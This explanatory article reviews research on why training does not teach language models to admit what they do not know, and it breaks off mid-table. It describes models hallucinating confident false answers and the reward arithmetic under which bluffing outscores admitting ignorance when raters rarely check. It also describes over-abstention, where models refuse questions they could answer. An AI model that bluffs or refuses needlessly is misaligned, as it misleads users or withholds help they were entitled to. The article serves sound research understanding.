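# Why training for helpfulness does not teach language models to say what they do not know, and what self-knowledge that would take

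## What a model can lack, and what saying so involves

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word should come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train the models to give helpful answers, and the models often answer anyway when they lack a fact that the answer needs. If the result is a plausible false statement presented as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. A model that said what it was missing would serve its users better. To do that, it would need some knowledge of what information it has, and ordinary training does little to encourage a model to acquire or use that knowledge.

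A model can lack different kinds of things. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a minor nineteenth-century botanist. The date exists and may be in an archive, but the model's training text mentioned it once or never. This is a knowledge gap, meaning that the answer needs a fact that the model's weights (the billions of numbers that store what it has learned) do not reliably hold. In a good reply, the model admits that it does not know the date, adds what it does know about the botanist, and perhaps suggests where to look.

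Suppose the user asks, "Did Maria approve the budget yesterday?" without providing the meeting minutes. The model has a context gap, because only the user, a document or the surroundings could supply the fact, and none of them has. More training text would not have helped. The model should say what is missing and ask for it.

A third user asks what the weather will be in Lyon on 3 May 2050. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses "weather of 2050" as its example of a question that a model should always answer with "I don't know", because nobody can know the answer. Asking the user for more detail or running a search would be a mistake, though the model can still describe an ordinary May in Lyon. A bare "I don't know" would be true in all three cases, but it would be a poor reply in the budget case, because one more sentence from the model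 might have produced the minutes.

All of these replies count as abstention, which means declining to commit to an answer, whether by saying so, by naming what is missing or by asking for it. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats abstention as a spectrum from expressing uncertainty to refusing outright. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline when they should. When a question is underspecified, meaning that the information given does not fix a single answer, the benchmark accepts a request for clarification or a reply that lays out several perspectives, but not a single answer with no disclaimer. The opposite fault is over-abstention, where a model declines although it had what it needed to answer.

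A model has a gap only when the information it needs is missing from both its weights and the conversation. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) reports on 400 cases in which experimenters removed the passage that a question relied on. In 13.5% of them, the model kept giving the right answer from memory, so removing the passage left no gap. In 43.8%, its answers varied from one attempt to the next, and in another 10.2% it gave the same wrong answer nearly every time. A user who checked a doubtful reply by asking again would be misled in those last cases, because a consistent answer looks like knowledge.

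Developers want their models to admit gaps in their knowledge. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask that Claude acknowledge "its own uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant", and they warn just as firmly against hedging everything. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, recommends clarifying questions when an action depends on assumptions about the user's intent, and lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from mistakes. Training can produce this behaviour only through the signals it contains.

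### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers start with random weights and train the model on a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. Formally, it lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the text, where xₜ is the token at position t. According to Anthropic's account of its own training, the model can predict the most likely next word by the end of this stage. Training on a biography that gives a person's birthday makes that date more probable after the person's name. If the name is rare, the effect is weak, but the model has still learned from thousands of other biographies that a date belongs there. The result is a base model, which treats an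 instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations turns the base model into one that responds to requests. Developers collect instructions paired with example answers and train the model on them. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, stresses that this training changes the model's weights, while examples that a user places in the conversation do not. The training objective is essentially the same as in pretraining, to make each next token more probable, but the tokens now come from answers that somebody considered good. The model learns the form and tone of these answers along with their content.

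The next stage is training on ratings, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, which was central to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. The fine-tuned model writes several replies to the same request, and people rank or compare them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply people will prefer. The developers then adjust the first model so that its replies score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original. They add the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model that changes enough can produce replies that score well for bad reasons. Some developers leave out the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

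The remaining stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code with tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Some developers of reasoning models start this stage with a model that already follows instructions and don't collect ratings of their own. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), such training "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". So if a model never points out a gap by writing, for example, "the problem does not give the interest rate", a reward for doing so has no effect. If every problem in the training set is complete, that remark would also never be the right reply.

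A model can answer one birthday question from well-stored knowledge and another with a guess, and word both replies with the same confidence, as in "She was born on 12 March 1831". A demonstration shows only the words to imitate, and a rater judges the words on the screen. A checking program compares the date with the right one, so it penalises a wrong guess but gives a lucky guess the same mark as knowledge. None of these provides a gap signal, which is anything in training, such as a label, a reward term or a required field, that treats a reply given without the needed information differently from one given with it. Many of the tests developers use to compare finished models have the same defect, since they give no credit for "I don't know".

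Developers can deliberately add a gap signal, and for context gaps the idea is fairly old. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2018 that mixes ordinary questions about a passage with questions the passage cannot answer. Anyone who can read the passage can label those questions. Knowledge gaps are harder to label because the right label depends on the model. The botanist's birthday may be a gap for a small model but not for a large one, and an annotator can't tell from the question alone, so developers first have to test the model itself.

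### Four steps from a gap to a reply

Even with a suitable signal in training, a model has to perform several operations to admit truthfully that it does not know something, and it can fail at any of them. For the question about Maria, the operations are as follows.

1. Work out what the answer requires: here, some record of what Maria did yesterday.
2. Take stock of what is in hand. The conversation holds one sentence, and the weights hold nothing about this Maria or about yesterday.
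3. Notice the difference between the two. This is detection.
4. Let the difference decide the reply, so that the model asks for the minutes and does not produce a likely-sounding yes.

Psychologists who study metacognition, the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking, distinguish monitoring from control, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. The first three steps are monitoring and the fourth is control. A model can do one without the other. For example, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found models that recognised when questions were ambiguous but hardly ever asked for clarification.

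It is harder for a model to check whether it has the birthday than whether it has the budget. The model can reread the conversation as it writes, but its weights have no index to search. It can find out whether it knows a date only by trying to produce one or by using some internal trace of how well it knows the subject. Experiments are needed to determine how good that trace is.

A missing fact is hard to detect because it leaves no mark in the text. The sentence about Maria is the same whether or not somebody has attached the minutes, so a model has to infer that they are missing from what the answer would require. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models detect omissions in a much easier setting. The experimenters gave each model a complete document, such as a long poem, and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, then asked which lines were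 missing. The best of 14 models averaged 71% on a score that rewards finding the missing lines and penalises naming lines that are still there. When the experimenters inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems.

They then put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. Their explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text, has nothing to act on where text is missing. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because a placeholder also shows where to look. The models dated from 2025 and earlier, so the scores will be out of date. But the test was also easier than ordinary use in one respect, because the models had the original to compare with the copy, whereas a user who forgets to attach the minutes gives the model nothing to compare.

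A model may also recognize that something is wrong but misidentify the problem. Liu, Peng and colleagues built a test of 650 cases in which a model could not answer for one of three reasons: it lacked documents, the question was ambiguous, or the model was not able enough to use what it had. The model had to choose between searching, asking the user and reasoning at greater length. The best one, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly 55% of the time, while a model that always asked the user would have scored 38%. Llama 3 70B came close to always asking, and identified 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 2% of the cases in which its own ability was at fault. In a typical error described in the paper, the user asks for the best yoga class in New York, the supplied document covers yoga classes in London, and the model asks whether the user meant London. The model does hold back from answering, but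 it asks the user to clarify a question that was already clear. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, but the distinction between the three causes still matters because each needs a different remedy.

### What a guess does to the person who reads it

Models' guesses would do less harm if readers recognised them as guesses. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether readers do in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone faced the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants could also consult an AI model. The researchers had chosen the model and the questions so that its advice was nearly always wrong.

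In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with access to it 6%. In a repeat of the experiment that used advice recorded in advance, the rates were 44% and 3%. Accuracy also fell, from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it across the conditions with no money at stake, so some participants with AI must have given up answers that they knew or could have reached. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rose with AI from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

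Financial incentives made people with AI a little more willing to say "I don't know." Participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know," and they saw a reminder of this with every question. Under these rules, people with AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. Whether participants had asked for the advice also made little difference. When it appeared automatically and no money was at stake, they said "I don't know" 1% of the time.

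Because the AI's advice was almost always wrong, sensible reliance on a good adviser cannot explain the sharp fall in "I don't know" answers. The design also limits how far the figures generalize, because the researchers asked only about film details and did not test advice that is usually right. They also did not compare an AI that guesses with one that admits it does not know, so it is not yet known how much of people's own caution such an admission would preserve.

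## Training on demonstrations written by people who know more than the model

A person who writes example answers for a language model draws on their own knowledge and usually cannot check whether the model shares it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that training a model on answers that rely on knowledge it lacks teaches it to hallucinate. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg gives the fullest written version of the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023).

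Schulman's example, as the news site The Decoder reported it, was a training question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the pretraining data covered the film, fine-tuning on this pair strengthens an existing link, and the model gets practice at retrieving what it has stored. If the data didn't cover the film, the model has nothing to retrieve, but fine-tuning still adjusts the weights to make "Solo" more probable. Goldberg sees two possible results. The model may memorise this one pair, which does no harm and little good. Or it may generalise, as developers hope it will from every example, and learn to produce a likely-sounding title when it has none stored, even if every answer in the training set is true.

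The same mismatch can make a model too cautious. Goldberg discusses developers who train a public model on answers copied from one of OpenAI's GPT models. The public model learns to state facts that it lacks but GPT had, and it may also learn to decline questions that it could have answered but GPT could not. A human demonstrator who writes "I'm not sure when she was born" about a botanist whose birthday the model has stored would also teach the model to decline questions it could answer.

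Goldberg limits the argument to questions that call on stored knowledge. Imitation works well for summarising a supplied text or writing a story. For questions of fact, Goldberg concludes that developers need reinforcement learning, because invented answers score badly in the long run. Schulman gave demonstrations a smaller role. They can supply the phrases for expressing doubt, but the model has to learn from rewards when to use them.

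One reader disputed this under Goldberg's post, pointing out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the models trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than both the base models and the models that also went through reinforcement learning. Another replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. Others objected that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so it can add the missing fact, as pretraining does. If so, the argument depends on whether a model learns the fact faster than it learns to answer without it.

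### Requests that arrive incomplete

Goldberg's exemption for supplied texts holds only when the demonstrator and the model have the same material. If an annotator consults the meeting minutes to answer "Did Maria approve the budget yesterday?", but the training set keeps only the question and the reply, the model is trained to answer without the minutes.

The selection of examples is probably a more common cause. People who assemble instruction data tend to choose requests that can be fulfilled and pair each with a complete answer, so the example response is seldom "you have not told me which budget". To change that, they would have to collect incomplete requests on purpose.

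The evidence on how rare admissions of ignorance are in ordinary instruction data is indirect. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that conventional fine-tuning forces a model to complete every answer whether or not it has the knowledge, but they don't count the admissions in the data. They also tested three small models on three benchmarks of questions with no proper answer, such as questions about invented concepts, and told the models that they could decline. Ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made two of the models decline less often on all three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the share of questions LLaMA-13B declined fell from 24% to 6%. The third model, LLaMA-7B, declined more often after the same fine-tuning.

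In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) searched the replies of Llama-2-7b-chat, a finished assistant from Meta, for phrases such as "I don't know" and "not sure" and found very few. The training data may have contained few such phrases, but later stages of training could also have removed them.

### What a model does with an unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested directly what a model learns from examples beyond its knowledge. They reason that on a familiar training question, the model can reduce its error by linking the question to its answer. On an unfamiliar one it lacks the associations to do so. It can still reduce its error over all the unfamiliar examples together, by settling on the single guess that does best on average:

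P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here sᵢ is the target answer (or the reward rule) for example i, L is the training loss, and P is a distribution over answers that ignores the question. In ordinary fine-tuning, the best P is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. If half of those answers are "B" and half are "C", the best P gives each letter a 50% probability. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this distribution whenever a later question was unfamiliar.

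Their main model was Llama 2 7B, and they measured its familiarity with the questions before fine-tuning it. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the right letter a probability below a cutoff that works out to about 70%.

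The multiple-choice experiment compared two fine-tuned models. The first was trained on data whose correct answers were spread evenly across the letters, and the second on data in which the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards 25% for each letter, and the second's towards 50% each for B and C.

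The trivia experiment used three training sets. The first gave the true answer to every question, and the model trained on it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and as questions became less familiar, its model said "I don't know" more often instead of answering wrongly. The third had just as many "I don't know" targets but placed them at random, and its model declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. So a model learns when to decline only if the "I don't know" targets are on questions that it cannot itself answer.

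Kang and colleagues then turned to reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. Abstaining earned −3 for one group of models and 0 for the other. On a four-option question, a random guess earns ¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the first group guessed and the second abstained. Goldberg's remedy therefore works only if abstaining earns more than a guess does on average. The models also needed to abstain some of the time before reinforcement learning began, so that there were abstentions to score. The experimenters had therefore fine-tuned them to abstain about half the time on the exam questions and 40% of the time on the trivia.

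In the last of these controlled experiments, Kang and colleagues trained reward models, which also have knowledge gaps, to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers, the reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers drifted towards 1, whether or not the answers were true. When those training examples were all wrong answers, the scores drifted towards 0.

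They used this finding to improve models that write short biographies and plot summaries. Training with a reward model that overrates falsehoods produces more of them, so they wanted one that gave low scores when it could not tell whether a statement was true. They built it from Llama 2 and trained it on text that Llama 2 had written and an automatic fact-checker had scored. Llama 2 writes mostly falsehoods on subjects it does not know, so the unfamiliar examples mostly had low scores. A comparison reward model was trained on text by GPT-3.5, which contained true statements that Llama 2 could not recognise as true, and it overrated replies on unfamiliar subjects. Models trained with the cautious reward model made far fewer false statements than those trained with the other, and about as many true ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, a model trained only on demonstrations described a small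 yellow dog and its owner Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

These were small models on narrow tasks, although the short-answer results also held for a second model, Mistral 7B. Kang and colleagues add that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real ones are partly familiar. The account also suggests a limit on what a model can learn this way when a request leaves out needed context. "I don't know" can serve as a blind guess because it suits every unfamiliar question, but to learn specific replies such as "Please send me the minutes", a model would have to work out what each request lacks.

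### Whether a model can simply learn the new facts

Goldberg's readers had suggested that fine-tuning might add the missing facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that it does so slowly and makes the model hallucinate more. They worked with PaLM 2-S, a Google model now several generations old, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts. When half the training questions were unknown, the model learned most of the known half first. If training stopped when performance peaked, the unknown questions did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them by then.

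When training continued until the model had learned everything, its accuracy on fresh test questions fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. With only unknown facts in the training set, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. Across all their runs, accuracy followed a simple line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

The model also got worse at questions that it had always answered correctly before. After full training on unknown facts alone, it got only 55.8% of them right. Accuracy fell even on types of question that were absent from the training data, so training on where places are could worsen answers about who founded what. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably picked up a habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman and Goldberg had predicted.

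*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different cause. It reports a similar loss in newer models, whose accuracy on facts they had known before fell by about 15 percentage points. The researchers then taught a model invented places and the countries they belonged to. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. If the harm came from practice at answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should do equal damage. After training on a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts and names of graded realism, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, increasing as the model's internal representation of the names became more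 like that of real cities. Kaplan and colleagues infer that new facts interfere with old ones stored under similar names.

This weakens Gekhman's result as support for Schulman and Goldberg's argument, but not the argument itself. Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right, whereas Goldberg was concerned with questions it could never answer. Kang's experiments tested such questions, and the models answered them in the way that the unfamiliar examples in their training data were answered. A habit of guessing only about realistic names would also fit the results with invented places, although the measurements inside the model favour interference as the explanation.

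### Rewriting the targets

Several groups arrived at much the same procedure for making the admissions fall on questions that the particular model cannot answer:

1. Take questions with known answers and have the model answer each one several times.
2. Work out the share of its answers that are right.
3. Mark the question as known to this model if the share reaches a chosen threshold, and as unknown otherwise.
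4. Keep a correct answer as the target for each known question, and write an admission as the target for each unknown one.
5. Fine-tune the same model on the result.

Cheng and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and required all ten to be right. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, call the share of right answers the expected accuracy and leave the threshold adjustable. In another version, they turn each sample into a separate training example, so that the mix of answers and refusals reflects how often the model was right. Zhang and colleagues compare a single answer with the correct one, or measure how much ten answers vary without checking whether they are right. Their training targets keep the correct answer and add "I am sure" or "I am unsure".

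Take the question of the year in which a little-known botanist was born, and suppose the right answer is 1831. Ten samples give 1828 three times, 1831 twice, 1834 twice, and 1825, 1838 and 1840 once each. Expected accuracy is 0.2. The scatter, measured as entropy (−Σ p ln p over the different answers), is 1.70, where ten identical answers would give 0 and ten different ones 2.30. The published rules would treat this question as follows:

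| Rule | Verdict on two right out of ten | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues: all ten must be right | Unknown | A fixed refusal |
| Kang and colleagues: unfamiliar if more than half are wrong | Unfamiliar | "I don't know" |
| Yang and colleagues, threshold | Known if the threshold is 0.2 or lower | "1831", or a refusal |
| Yang and colleagues, one target per sample | Partly known | "1831" twice and a refusal eight times |
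| Zhang and colleagues, single answer | Uncertain in eight draws out of ten | "1831", usually with "I am unsure" |
| Zhang and colleagues, scatter | Uncertain if in the more scattered half of the questions | "1831" with "I am unsure" or "I am sure" |
| Gekhman and colleagues: known if any sample is right | Weakly known | "1831" |

The same ten answers can lead to a refusal or to a plain statement of fact, depending on the threshold developers choose. The threshold sets how often the model may be wrong before it should refuse, and the right level depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

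The procedure does reduce guessing. When Gekhman and colleagues took the half of their training answers that the model didn't know and replaced them with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. Extra training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered. After the same kind of training, Zhang's models declined to answer 87% to 99% of the questions with no proper answer, including those with false premises. Refusal training can still fail, however, when a question links a familiar name to something false.

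### Labels that fit one model at one time

Cheng and colleagues also tested training a model on labels made from another model's answers. Llama-2-7b-chat could reliably answer 45% of their test questions, so refusing every question would have been correct 55% of the time. After training on labels made from its own answers, the model answered correctly or rightly declined in 74.8% of cases. That figure fell to 69.0% with labels made from the answers of Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, and to 61.9% with labels from Baichuan2 7B, not far above the 55% for refusing everything.

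Most of the loss came from needless refusals. When trained on its own labels, the model declined about 43% of the questions it had been able to answer. It declined 61% of them with Mistral's labels and 81% with Baichuan's. Goldberg had predicted this for a model that copies somebody else's caution. But the borrowed sets contained many refusals, so part of the effect may be that the model simply learned to refuse more. A control like Kang's, with the number of refusals held equal, would separate the two explanations.

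Labels can also go out of date for the model that produced them. Yang and colleagues define "known" relative to a particular version of a model, and each round of training makes a new version. In Kaplan's main experiment, accuracy on known facts that were left out of the training data peaked at 93% early on and later fell to about 78%, so by the end the model could no longer state roughly one in six of the facts it could state at the peak. A developer who had labelled those facts as known beforehand and used them in the next round would be training the model to assert facts it could no longer state. Training on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples caused a smaller fall from the peak, of 7.4 points. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 by penalising the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, which should also keep the labels accurate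 for longer.

A model can also learn a fact during training. Zhang's targets include the true answer, so a model trained on "1831. I am unsure" is also being taught the date. Zhang and colleagues went through the data only once, and Gekhman's results suggest that a model learns few new facts that quickly. With longer training, the model could learn the date and still say it is unsure. Developers can keep the labels accurate by retesting the model after each round, but Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to label one dataset once.

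### The cost in needless refusals

Yang and colleagues measure over-abstention as how often the trained model refuses questions that it answered correctly before training. Their prudence score is the share of refusals among questions that the model failed before training and still does not answer correctly. Their honesty score averages prudence with one minus over-abstention, so a model that refuses everything scores one half.

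By a similar measure, Cheng's model refused 43% of answerable questions, a large share even though the labels were made for that model. This is partly because the threshold is strict, and a question that the model gets right nine times out of ten counts as unknown. Cheng and colleagues report that stricter thresholds make the model more truthful, but some of that gain comes from how they define truthfulness, since their measure counts more refusals as correct when the threshold rises.

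A further stage of training recovered many of the lost answers. It used pairs of replies that ranked a correct answer above a refusal on questions the model knew, and a refusal above a wrong answer on questions it didn't. Correct answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3% of all questions, while correct refusals fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. On a second set of questions, taken from real Google searches, this model did slightly worse overall than the one trained on demonstrations alone. Increasing the model's size helped more. Llama-2-70b-chat, trained only on demonstrations with its own labels, answered or refused correctly on 80.6% of the trivia questions and needlessly refused 10.8% of the full set, compared with 19.2% for the 7B model.

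Developers and researchers have taken up the approach. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the instruction data for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that search for documents before answering. For such a model, the right label depends on the retrieved text as well as the weights. The model should give the botanist's year of birth if its search finds a biography of her, and decline to answer if it finds nothing useful.

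## Ratings that cannot see what the model knows

Schulman and Goldberg expected rewards to teach a model when to admit ignorance, which demonstrations could not do. But when the rewards are ratings, the rater, whether a person or a reward model, has only the prompt and the reply. The rating can therefore be written as r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the reply. It does not depend on the model's information state k, which consists of what its weights store and what the conversation has supplied so far.

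Suppose a user asks for the botanist's birthday and the rater has no way to check the date. Training favours the reply with the highest rating:

y* = argmax_y r(x, y)

The highest-rated answer is the same whether or not a model has stored the date. If "She was born on 12 March 1831" rates higher than "I don't know her birthday", both models score best by giving a date. If the admission rates higher, both score best by declining, and the model that knows the date learns to withhold it. A model that ignores whether it knows the date can therefore score as well as one that takes this into account. The rater doesn't favour the stored date over an invented one, since both look equally good. If a model still gives the stored date, it does so because of its earlier training and the usual penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

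*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes a philosophical version of this argument. It borrows Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech without concern for truth, and describes training on ratings as "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". It cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to medical questions over physicians', although nobody had separately checked the accuracy of either. DeVilling's description fits claims that raters cannot check, but is too strong for claims they can.

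### How much checking it would take

An invented example shows how much difference partial checking makes. A confident reply earns 1, unless the rater checks it and finds it wrong, in which case it earns −1. An admission of ignorance always earns 0.3. Let p be the chance that the confident reply is right and c the chance that the rater checks it. The rater catches an error with probability c(1 − p), and each error caught costs 2 points, so a confident reply earns on average

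1 − 2c(1 − p)

| Chance of being right | No checking | 20% checked | 50% checked | All checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If a rater checks two of the ten facts in a reply (20%), a model that is certain to be wrong still earns 0.6 by bluffing, twice what it would earn by admitting ignorance. Right answers earn more than wrong ones, so training encourages the model to be right when it can, but at this rate it never encourages the model to admit ignorance. When the model is certain to be wrong, admitting ignorance earns more than bluffing only if raters check more than 35% of claims. When it has an even chance of being right, they have to check more than 70%.

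A heavier penalty could make up for rare checks. If each error the rater caught scored −9, checking 7% of claims would be enough to deter a model that was certain to be wrong. Ordinary ratings have no such penalty, because raters mostly compare two replies, and a reply with a serious error only loses the comparison.

### How raters treat a hedge

The example assumes that people rate an admission of ignorance below a confident reply they haven't checked. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a similar preference in 2023 systems. They gave a public reward model questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?", each followed only by the opening words of a reply. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. None of the openings included an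 answer, so the differences in score came from the wording alone.

Zhou and colleagues then examined the human ratings behind that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected replies and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected replies, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters therefore disliked hedges but did not favour emphasis. The differences are small, and some hedged replies may have lost because their content was worse. But a model can mislead people without emphasis, since participants in another of the experiments chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

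A rater who cannot check the facts has a sensible reason to prefer unhedged replies. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that, in its tests, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But if raters consistently choose unhedged replies, they train the model to stop hedging, and they lose a clue to which answers are wrong. The hedges in that study were already of limited use, because 75.3% of the wrong answers had none.

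Raters also see one reply at a time, but the value of hedging depends on whether a model hedges in the right places across many replies. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges attached to exactly those turns on which an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of the correct ones did not change significantly. When the system placed the hedges using its own estimate of its uncertainty, 69% of them fell on errors. People accepted 49% of the correct turns that it hedged by mistake, compared with 87% without hedges. So people discount a hedged reply even when it is right, and a rater who does the same will penalise useful hedges along with useless ones.

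Newer reward models still penalise hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent ones, including the leader on a public ranking, along with the model that Zhou and colleagues had used. This time the replies contained answers, and the hedged version differed only in opening with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model would rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong answer. When the researchers hedged the right answer and left the wrong one plain, the models' accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6%. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models also gave the same reply a higher score when it ended with a higher stated confidence.

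### Raters who can check

Developers can raise c by hiring expert raters or giving raters search tools. In the invented example, if raters check everything, admitting ignorance scores better on average than guessing whenever the chance of being right is below 65%. To score highest, the model then has to estimate that chance, which depends on its information state. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a general rule for when a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Abstaining is then the better choice when confidence is below λ/(1 + λ).

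A direct test would give search tools to some raters and not to others, and compare the models trained on each group's ratings. Fein and colleagues offer an indirect test, because they separated the questions that a reward model could answer from those it could not. The reward models scored plain replies higher than hedged ones on both sets of questions, so being able to answer did not remove the bias.

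The researchers then altered the reward models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. They took the difference between the average activations for hedged and plain replies, and removed that component whenever the model scored a reply. Every reward model then preferred plain answers on questions where it could pick the right answer and hedged answers where it could not. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The reward models had therefore held usable information about their own knowledge, but their bias against hedges had masked it.

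This restores only part of the missing signal, because it reflects what the reward model knows rather than k, which is what the model in training knows. If the model in training has stored the botanist's birthday and the reward model has not, the altered reward model will favour a hedge where a plain answer would be better. Kang's cautious reward model, which gave low scores to statements it could not recognise as true, has the same limitation.

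A rater who knows the answer may also fail to use it. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a component of the activations did not solve this, since it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

The rating form can hide a rater's ignorance. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not express a real preference, and point out that answers to opinion surveys change sharply when the form offers "I don't know". A rater who must choose between two birthdays without being able to check either has to guess, much as the model does. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters from a set of judgments about harm, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the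 prompts. They accept that ratings are more reliable when one reply is clearly better, but a rater comparing two plausible dates cannot tell which is better. An option such as "I cannot tell which is true" would at least let developers set those comparisons aside.

### Questions that pay off a turn later

Expertise and search tools don't help a rater check the answer to "Did Maria approve the budget yesterday?", because the rater doesn't know Maria either. But a careful rater can see that the prompt doesn't include the meeting minutes and give a confident "yes" a lower rating. Ratings could therefore, in principle, provide a training signal about context gaps, where the prompt lacks the information needed to answer.

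Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest why models often do not ask when a request is unclear. Raters usually judge only the next reply, and at that point a complete answer that guesses what the user meant looks more useful than a question, which helps only after the user has replied. If the user could mean either of two budgets, an answer about one of them will please any rater who has that budget in mind.

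To fix this, they rate the reply after the conversation has continued. They used real search questions for which several people had given different acceptable answers, and treated each answer as belonging to a separate simulated user. The model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied, and the model then answered. The clarifying question scored well if many users got the answer they expected.

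For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models with a standard reward model that scored the question alone. They measured the results with F1, which compares the models' final answers with those the users expected and here runs from 0 to 100.

| Starting model | Before training on ratings | Rated on the question alone | Rated on the final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
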